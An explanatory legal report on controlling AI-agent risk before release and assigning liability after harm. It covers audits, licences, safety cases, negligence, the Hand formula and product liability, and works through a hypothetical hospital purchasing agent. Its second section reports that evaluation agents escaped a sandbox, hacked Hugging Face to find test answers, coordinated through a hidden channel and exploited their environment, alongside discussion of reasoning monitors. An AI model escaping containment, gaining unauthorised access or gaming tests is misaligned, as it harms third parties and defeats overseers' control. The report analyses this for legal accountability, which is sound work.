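# Controlling the risks of AI agents before release and assigning responsibility after harm: audits, licensing and safety cases

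## How the law controls dangerous conduct before and after harm

Lawmakers can control dangerous conduct in two broad ways. They can set requirements that apply before anyone is harmed, such as a driving test or the approval of a new medicine. Lawyers call this *ex ante* control. Lawmakers can also hold people responsible after harm happens, through compensation to the victim or a criminal penalty, which lawyers call *ex post* liability.

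Legal controls before and after harm both apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through many steps and act on the world with little human direction. When an agent does damage, a court may have to decide who pays, and under much of the existing law that depends on what a person intended or whether a person was careless. Governments also have to decide what a company must show before it releases an agent or puts one to work, and they can use tools such as audits, licences and safety cases.

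### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn a model into an agent by using extra software, called scaffolding, to connect it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The agent then repeatedly plans and acts through these tools.

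Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it worked with minimal oversight, pursued a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, changed its surroundings directly, and coped with loosely worded instructions. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without human help and to write to a computer as well as read from it. The survey also notes that an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, a difference that matters for the law.

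In a hypothetical case, a company that buys supplies for several hospitals uses an AI purchasing agent. An employee tells the agent to cut costs by ten per cent before the end of the quarter. The agent compares orders with stock records and cancels one hospital's standing order for dialysis tubing because it looks larger than the hospital's recorded use. The records are incomplete because one ward logs its stock in a separate system. Nine days later the hospital runs out of tubing and has to postpone a patient's treatment, and the patient suffers lasting injury. Nobody at the company wanted this, and nobody there knew about the cancellation until the hospital telephoned. Milder failures have reportedly happened already. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent a user's money without authorisation.

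The purchasing agent case involves several parties. The developer is the organisation that trained the model or built a system on it. Often one firm trains the model and another builds the system, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they surveyed ran on just three families of models. The deployer is the purchasing company that put the agent to use, and the user is the employee who typed the instruction. The hospital and the patient suffer the loss. The patient is a third party, with no contract with anyone who made or ran the agent.

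According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the user sets the agent's goals and limits through the prompt, while the developer determines what the agent can do and which safeguards it has. The deployer typically controls which accounts the agent can reach and whether a person must confirm its actions, among other things. So the employee could have excluded medical supplies from the savings target, the company could have required confirmation, and the developer could have built in a pause before any cancellation. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a patient relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer, deployer, platform and user could each have taken precautions that would have prevented the harm, and Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about whose would have been the least burdensome.

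### Liability after harm

The hospital probably has the simplest claim. If the company promised in its contract to keep supplies coming, it broke that promise, and a court may not need to ask why. The patient has no contract with the company and has to rely on tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs sue for compensation. The state may also prosecute if someone has committed a crime.

For most crimes a prosecutor must prove *mens rea*, the mental state that the offence requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US legislatures, reduces these mental states to four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least blameworthy and explains that the drafters wanted them to replace older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. Pennsylvania is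 one of the US states with a version of the code in force. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, a person intends a result when it is their "conscious object" to cause it.

An employee who wanted the hospital to run short would have acted with purpose, and one who was practically certain that it would run short would have acted with knowledge. An employee who saw a serious risk to patients and went ahead anyway would be reckless, and one who missed a risk so obvious that overlooking it was a gross failure of care would be criminally negligent. The employee in the example typed a routine instruction and thought no more about it, so a prosecutor would have very little evidence for any of the four.

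Some torts also depend on intention. In deceit, a person makes a false statement without believing it, intends someone to rely on it, and causes loss. Suppose the agent's email to the supplier wrongly stated that the hospital had closed its dialysis unit. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, considered such statements in its July 2026 guidance, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce would hold a person liable in deceit for an AI-generated statement only if the person knew enough about what the system would state and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about whether it was true.

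That leaves negligence, which is the usual route to compensation for harm that nobody meant. A claimant has to establish four things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. A company that buys for hospitals can foresee that patients depend on its orders, so the patient has a reasonable argument here. The argument weakens further up the chain. In the summary by another law firm, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the Taskforce regards careless users and the developers of narrowly targeted applications as likely defendants, but thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee.
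- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. The conduct in question is human conduct, such as the decision to let the agent cancel orders without confirmation. On false statements by chatbots, Slaughter and May report, the Taskforce likewise looks to careless choices in design, testing and deployment and not to the output itself.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach. If a strike at the factory would have stopped the tubing anyway, the claim fails. It can also fail if some later event breaks the chain, although the Taskforce accepts that a deployer or developer could be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.
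- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The patient's injury plainly qualifies. Courts are more reluctant where the loss is purely financial, such as the hospital's bill for emergency supplies.

### The Hand formula

Breach is often the hardest of these to argue about, because "reasonable care" has no obvious measure. The best-known attempt to supply one comes from a court case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 the barge broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

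Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss it guards against, weighted by the chance of that loss. In a crowded wartime harbour, with tugs constantly shifting barges about, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

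To apply the same calculation to the purchasing company, suppose it could require a human buyer to confirm any cancellation of medical supplies, which would take staff time worth $5,000 a year. Without this rule, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of wrongly cancelling a critical order, which would cause a loss of $2 million. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000 a year. The rule costs a quarter of that, so the company was careless not to adopt it. Strictly, the company should compare the cost with the expected loss that the precaution removes. If the buyer would catch nine in ten bad cancellations, the rule would reduce the expected loss by $18,000 a year, which is still more than it costs. If the only available precaution were a person rechecking every order of every kind, at $60,000 a year, the company could leave it out without being careless.

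The result is only as reliable as the estimates. If the estimated chance of harm drops to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $2,000, which is less than the cost of the check, and the company is not negligent under the formula. Hand put no figures into his own formula, and lawyers mostly use it to organise an argument. Harbour owners had long experience of how often barge moorings fail, but a company with a new agent may have no comparable experience.

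### Liability without personal fault

Under strict liability, a claimant must show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Legislatures and courts have reserved this rule for particular dangers, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. If it covered purchasing agents, the patient would have to prove that the agent cancelled the order and that this caused the injury, but not that the company should have acted differently. Strict liability is the exception, however. According to Slaughter and May's account of the Taskforce's view, a person in England who suffers harm that is no one's fault normally bears the loss, unless a contract provides otherwise.

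Product liability, which makes manufacturers answer for defective products, is only partly strict. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects in US law. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor, however careful it was. For a design defect, courts generally ask whether the product could reasonably have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. Most harmful outputs of AI systems stem from training, so Herbosch expects courts to treat them as design defects. Manufacturers also have a duty to warn. The patient might therefore argue that the developer should have designed the agent to stop before cancelling medical orders, or should have warned the company that the agent would rely on incomplete stock records.

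English law offers the patient less protection. Its strict product liability regime covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but the Taskforce thinks it probably matters for AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. On that view, the regime probably would not apply to the purchasing agent, which is only software.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another commits on its behalf, as an employer can be for an employee. The Taskforce rejects it for AI agents, even those that do an employee's job, on the grounds that an AI tool is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. The company could still be vicariously liable for its employee, but only if the employee was careless in using the agent.

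### Control before harm

Ex ante control differs from all of this first in its timing, because it can apply before anyone has suffered harm. An inspector can act against the purchasing company on the day it switches the agent on, months before any hospital runs short. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, even if the breach harmed nobody.

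The burden of proof also shifts. After an accident, the patient has to prove the case against the company, usually with much less information than the company has. A firm that needs a permit has to satisfy the authority before it starts, and the authority can refuse if the evidence is weak. Some advance rules shift less of the burden. Under a reporting duty like California's, the state still has to prove that the developer broke the rule, but it does not have to prove injury or causation.

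According to Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), risk regulation usually works through an expert agency and tries to reduce harm across a whole population, whereas liability compensates individuals. A fine on the purchasing company would not compensate the patient. Legislatures can also adopt one without the other. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's observation that the EU's AI Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not deal with liability between private parties. *Acting with AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in SB 53, which does not settle how user, developer and design should share responsibility after an agent has done harm.

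Three ex ante controls come up repeatedly in proposals for AI, and each would have put a different question to the purchasing company.

In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements or claims. The auditor checks records, tests and working practices against these and reports where they fall short. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, also call internal reviews audits. If the company claimed that its staff supervised the agent, an auditor would have asked for the approval records and found none for cancellations.

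A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and can withdraw it. Here the authority would have asked the company to show that the agent could handle medical orders safely before it handled any. It might have granted a licence that let the agent propose cancellations but not make them.

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer typically writes it, and the developer or a regulator can then use it to decide whether to deploy the system. For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that it will not interrupt the supply of critical items at these hospitals. That claim would rest on further claims that the agent can tell which items are critical, that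 the stock records are complete, and that a person confirms any cancellation. Anyone looking for evidence that the stock records were complete would have had a fair chance of discovering the ward with its own system.

Legal systems combine control before harm with liability after it. A driver must pass a test and hold a licence before driving on the road, and in many countries must carry insurance. The police can fine the driver for speeding even on an empty street. If the driver then hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue for negligence, and the licence is no defence. A court may also take the licence away. Liability also affects conduct before harm occurs because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent it.

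Driving suits this arrangement because most crashes involve a driver whose attention and choices a court can examine. A court is less certain to find such a person behind harm caused by an AI agent. The European think tank interface expects existing liability rules in the EU and the United States to apply to AI agents, but warns that it can be hard to hold anyone, including developers and users, accountable when neither group intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it.

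## Why intention and carelessness are hard to find when an AI agent does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safety filters used in its public products to measure the models' full ability, and it had confined the AI agents to an isolated test environment. Although nobody had told them to, the agents left that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

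Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models its users download. It did not know whose system had attacked it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, which OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never intended to release.

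The law firm HSF Kramer, working from what both companies had disclosed by 23 July, summarised OpenAI's position as being that it had not known of the agents' conduct beforehand, instructed it or foreseen it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, likewise describes actions that "no human directed", but it gives less support to the claim that the company did not foresee them. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

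So the argument is mostly about what OpenAI knew or should have expected, and it has already reached the courts. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued for an order against further unauthorised access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party to that suit. California's attorney general sued on 16 November, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

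### Whose knowledge would make it a crime

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him, but reports that lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors could charge anyone on the actual facts.

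The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 illustrates the difficulty. Both companies are American, so a British prosecutor would first need a link to the UK, but the Act defines its mental elements clearly enough to test them against the incident. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that at the time. The offence does not require malice or damage, so a hacker who breaks in out of curiosity commits it. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, published by The Record, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but his view therefore settles little under section 1.

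The most obvious suspect is whoever started the evaluation. That person caused computers to run and intended the agents to break into programs, since this was the test. But OpenAI was entitled to attack those programs, which were practice targets inside the test environment. The charge would fail even though the Act does not require the intention to concern any particular computer, because the person must still intend access that is unauthorised and know that it is.

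The team that saw the unauthorised internet access in late May knew more, but nothing suggests that it wanted the agents to go further, and what it knew did not spread widely. The evaluations resumed after a related security incident on 5 July, but by OpenAI's account, the leaders who responded to that incident did not know that the agents had been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI's employees may together have known most of the relevant facts, but English criminal courts generally look for one sufficiently senior person with the guilty state of mind and do not add together what several employees knew.

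The agents chose the target, but they cannot commit the offence, because only a person can.

Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether the act will impair the computer's operation. "Doing an act" includes causing one to be done. However, HSF Kramer points out that the recklessness concerns only the damage. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's network without caring what breaks is plainly guilty. A researcher who thinks the agents might get out and carries on regardless is reckless in the everyday sense but probably outside section 3, unless they deliberately avoided finding out, which English courts can treat as knowledge.

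Prosecutors in the United States would have similar trouble, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires them to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, argues that the first company to which this happened could say it did not know its agents were capable of it, but that no company could say so after several incidents.

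Kajunju's argument is persuasive about risk but weaker about knowledge. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that happened over 100,000 test runs, the company could be nearly certain that some agent would escape this year but have no reason to expect an escape in any particular run. Criminal courts usually ask about the particular act, so the numbers support a charge of recklessness much better than one of knowledge, and recklessness is often not enough for unauthorised access.

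LASST has tried to avoid some of these obstacles by suing in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. It relies on California's own anti-hacking statute, which also refers to knowing access. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a claim based on what the company knew. LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, but it still has to prove the company's knowledge.

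### Whether the agents had intentions of their own

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the view that they are ordinary software. In the extracts OpenAI published, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another held back because Hugging Face was outside its task, until a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. If employees had written these notes, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of knowledge under section 1.

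The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, and that courts should instead judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards. There is good reason not to take the agents' notes at face value, because a model learns to write from human text, including text about scruples, and its stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in test questions that changed models' answers, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned it.

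But behaviour is also evidence, and here it suggests intention. Most of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face when they already had the correct answer to their task. OpenAI found that many continued because they had read a description of the test online and wrongly concluded that the answer alone would not earn a pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found it. Days of pointless effort are hard to explain without mentioning a goal and a false belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters if treating it as though it has them reliably predicts what it does. Philosophers who think that intention requires consciousness or real understanding will not accept this, and the incident cannot settle the disagreement.

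Courts can decide whose state of mind counts in law without settling whether an AI agent has intentions. They routinely attribute the knowledge of directors and staff to a company, which has no mind of its own. Even if the agents meant to break in, a legal rule would have to attribute that intention to OpenAI, and existing rules may not do so. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI agents, while HSF Kramer considers the point untested.

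Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a limited form of attribution that would treat some AI conduct as intentional under particular legal doctrines, without making the AI system a legal person. This could allow a court to find the intention required for deceit in the purchasing agent's false email about the dialysis unit, and to make the purchasing company pay even though no employee knew of the email.

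Some legislatures have already written rules that partly depend on what an AI system appears to be trying to do. In California, New York and Illinois, reportable AI incidents include those in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how hard this is to apply to OpenAI's agents. The agents got around restrictions, which looks deceptive, but they may just have used every available means of solving the task. Anyone applying Gervais and Nay's approach would need a test that distinguishes deception from this kind of problem-solving.

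The approach is also easier to accept in civil law than in criminal law. A civil court decides who should bear a loss, and it may be fair to place that loss on the company that profits from the agent. A criminal conviction expresses blame, and it would be odd to blame a company for a purpose that nobody in it had.

### Asking what the programmer knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to identify a state of mind behind automated trades. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that set its own prices. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside market prices. B2C2's program found too few orders to work from, so it used a fallback price its programmer had entered for such an event. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing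 out other customers' positions, bought ether from B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. In its defence, Quoine relied on the common law rule that a contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But two programs had made these contracts, and no human at either firm had been watching. The majority of the judges held that the relevant knowledge was that of the person who programmed B2C2's system, from the time of programming until the trades took place. The defence failed because he had entered the fallback price to protect his firm if the market dried up, and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would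 have let Quoine undo them.

The court in *Quoine* could look to what the programmer knew, without deciding whether the program knew anything, because the program was deterministic. It always did what its instructions laid down for a given input. OpenAI's engineers, however, wrote no instruction to attack Hugging Face, and the agents worked out how to do it themselves. The engineers did not know of the attack, so a claim that depends on their knowledge fails. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

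Mance's question works better for agents. Any honest person who had watched the agents enter Hugging Face would have recognised the access as unauthorised. A court could use that hypothetical reaction to decide whether a contract should stand. It would not be a suitable basis for a criminal charge, because the defendant would be found guilty on the basis of what someone else would have known.

### Foreseeable to whom, and in how much detail

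Negligence requires that harm of this kind was reasonably foreseeable, not that anyone knew it would happen. Whether it was foreseeable depends a good deal on how a court describes the harm. If the court describes it narrowly, as agents attacking an outside company to steal the answers to a test, few people would have predicted it, and Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected it. If the court describes it broadly, as agents under pressure cheating and getting around their limits, the behavior was well known. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported some months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

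English courts tend to describe the harm broadly, so a claimant has to show that the kind of damage was foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from a work party on an island while their officers slept, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The officers had not told them to do it, but the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. The offenders were under its officers' control, and were likely to escape by boat if the officers failed to keep watch.

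Evidence beyond what the internal team saw in late May also weakens OpenAI's position on foreseeability. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He has not yet proved that in court, but much of his evidence on this point could come from OpenAI's own report.

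Other victims will have a harder time proving carelessness. The purchasing company in the dialysis example had no earlier incident to learn from. If no agent had ever misread stock records in that way, a court might find that a reasonable company would not have expected it. The first victim of a new kind of failure may therefore get nothing, even though a second victim with the same injury would have a good claim.

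### Reasonable care without an established practice

When courts judge whether someone was careless, they often begin with what others in the trade do. A surgeon can point to accepted surgical practice, but companies that test agents for dangerous abilities have had little time to develop one. Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to California's suit by saying it appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

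A shared problem does not excuse anyone. Judge Learned Hand rejected a version of that excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the weather warnings. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

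OpenAI's own practice may matter more than the industry's. It already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, which covered most of its internal use of coding agents but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred. Leaving the safety filters on during those evaluations would have spoiled the measurement, but OpenAI could have monitored the models without affecting it. Under Hand's formula, the burden of this precaution would have been the modest cost of extending an existing system.

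OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This gives a claimant only limited evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, using what it learned from the investigation. A court would have to ask what the monitoring available in early July would have caught, and judge OpenAI by what it could reasonably have known then. The other terms of the formula are also uncertain, because there was no record of past escapes and the possible loss ranged from some wasted staff time to the failure of important infrastructure.

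### Proving breach when nobody can read the model

If Hugging Face brought a claim over the test environment, it would need to show that OpenAI ran the agents with too little isolation and monitoring. People made those decisions, and their emails and logs can serve as evidence. Much writing on AI liability treats engineers' inability to read a model's reasons from its internal numbers as the main obstacle, but this opacity hardly matters here because Hugging Face would not need to explain why the agents attacked.

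Opacity matters more if the claimant says that OpenAI trained the model badly. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment at a rising rate during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened. If a developer with complete access to its own model cannot be more definite, a claimant's expert probably can't be either.

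Claimants also have to obtain the evidence. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders did not know in July, including how secure the test environment was, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. A claimant needs much the same facts to prove carelessness. OpenAI has since disclosed several of them voluntarily. But the California Attorney General, who has subpoena powers, complains that the company gave him little beyond public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A small company with an ordinary legal budget would be in a weaker position than the Attorney General to obtain evidence.

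Common-law courts have long been able to infer carelessness from an accident itself when the victim cannot tell what went wrong. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto someone's head, a court may infer that someone was careless, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people take care. This inference depends on everyday experience. Judges have no such experience of AI agents, so they could not easily say that agents never escape from well-run tests.

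### Causation when several companies shaped the agent

OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and ran it, so Hugging Face would have only one company to pursue. The purchasing agent is more typical. One firm might train a general model, a second might fine-tune it by training it further on hospital purchasing records, and a third might deploy it and tell it to cut costs. After the tubing runs out, the developer can blame the fine-tuning, the fine-tuner can blame behavior the model already had, and both can blame the instruction to cut costs.

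The law can deal with harm that has several causes. If the patient shows that the harm would not have happened but for the carelessness of two of the firms, an English court can order either one to pay in full and leave them to divide the cost between themselves. But the patient has no way to show what each firm contributed.

On this point, an AI agent's conduct can be easier to investigate than a person's, because an expert can run the same model again. The expert could give the stock records to the original model and to the fine-tuned one, with and without the instruction to cut costs, and count how often each cancels the order. OpenAI did something similar after the incident and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

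Even a result as strong as that may not prove causation where many agents are at work. Suppose that each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of breaking out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to LASST's complaint, as Constantin reports it, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel. If each had a 5 per cent chance of breaking out (an invented figure), at least one escape would be practically certain. Safeguards that cut each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 0.05 per cent, would still leave a 45 per cent chance that at least one escaped. The claimant would win narrowly, because the safeguards would more likely than not have prevented the harm. With 2,000 agents, the chance of an escape despite the safeguards would be 63 per cent, and the claim would fail. But agents that share discoveries, as these did, are not independent, so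 an expert would need a more complicated model, which the other side would dispute.

Reruns also require the original model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype after the incident, so the likely defendant holds the best evidence about it.

### Losses that are only financial

Even if Hugging Face proved all of this, it might still not be compensated. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, but nobody was hurt and no equipment broke. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses like these, mainly because one careless act can cause them for an almost unlimited number of people.

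In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The English Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on further batches it could have made before the power came back. In 2019, the Supreme Court of California similarly refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

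Hugging Face would argue that its servers and data were its property and that the agents had damaged them. Courts have not settled how far interference with data counts as property damage, and copying a dataset leaves the original unchanged. A Hugging Face customer that lost a day's work would have an even weaker claim, much like the shops near the gas leak. Agents mostly act through computers, so much of the harm they do is likely to be of this kind.

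### Missing rules and missing evidence

The main difficulty with breach and causation is proving them. The rules already cover a company that runs dangerous agents without watching them, and the facts exist in logs, messages and stored models. The law firm HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. Better access to that record would help claimants more than a new theory of machine intention. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co, another law firm, expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the agents, though it thought it was too early to say whether anyone had broken the law.

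The standard of care is missing partly because it takes time to develop. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a laboratory that runs a similar test without monitoring in 2027 will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

The criminal law has a gap because neither section of the Computer Misuse Act covers someone who recklessly releases an agent. If no person intended or knew of the access, more evidence will only confirm that. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since Parliament wrote the offences for people who knowingly break in. The limit on compensation for financial loss is also a gap, but it predates AI and leaves the victims of careless builders uncompensated too.

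In the remaining case, the developer and the deployer both took every precaution a reasonable company would have taken, and the agent did harm that nobody could have foreseen. No document would help the claimant, because nobody was at fault.

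## How liability law can be changed to cover AI agents

Scholars and campaigners have proposed several changes to liability law that would help people harmed by AI agents. US senators from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposals differ in what a victim has to prove and who pays, and only some would compensate a victim when nobody was careless.

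The purchasing agent from the dialysis example can serve as a test case if we add the supplier as a second victim, alongside the injured patient. Suppose the supplier believes the agent's false email about the closure of the dialysis unit and sells off tubing it had made to the hospital's specification, losing $80,000. A rule that helps the patient may not help the supplier, because the supplier's loss is purely financial.

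### Ascribed intentions and objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two techniques to stop companies from escaping liability by acting through AI systems. Courts already use both techniques for people and companies.

Ayres and Balkin describe two ways to apply liability rules that depend on intent to AI programs. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, whatever happens inside it. Or the court could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, asking whether they took reasonable care where a rule would normally require proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If human professionals owe a higher duty, as a trustee does to a beneficiary, a company that uses AI for the same work would owe it too. Ayres and Balkin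 do not think anyone should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

Ayres and Balkin treat programs differently from people because subjective standards protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats had to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people unsure where the legal line falls might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. But its developer can fear a lawsuit, and might make the program refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving information would not justify a subjective standard for something without a subjective state of mind, but the developer would still have an incentive to be overcautious.

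Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it invents some. If the person is a public figure, a defamation claim under US law requires "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They would ask whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its output, rather than look for malice in the chatbot. The user, unlike the chatbot, does have intentions. Someone who writes a prompt to obtain damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, and then publishes the result would be acting with actual malice.

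ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Under an objective standard, a claimant does not have to prove a state of mind but still has to show what reasonable care would have involved.

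The patient in the dialysis example would therefore gain little, because negligence is already an objective standard. The supplier would gain more, because a supplier's acting on the email was foreseeable and a court could therefore presume the intention that deceit requires. But deceit also requires a false statement made without belief in its truth, and a presumption about consequences does not establish that. The supplier would have to show that the purchasing company took too little care over what its agent wrote.

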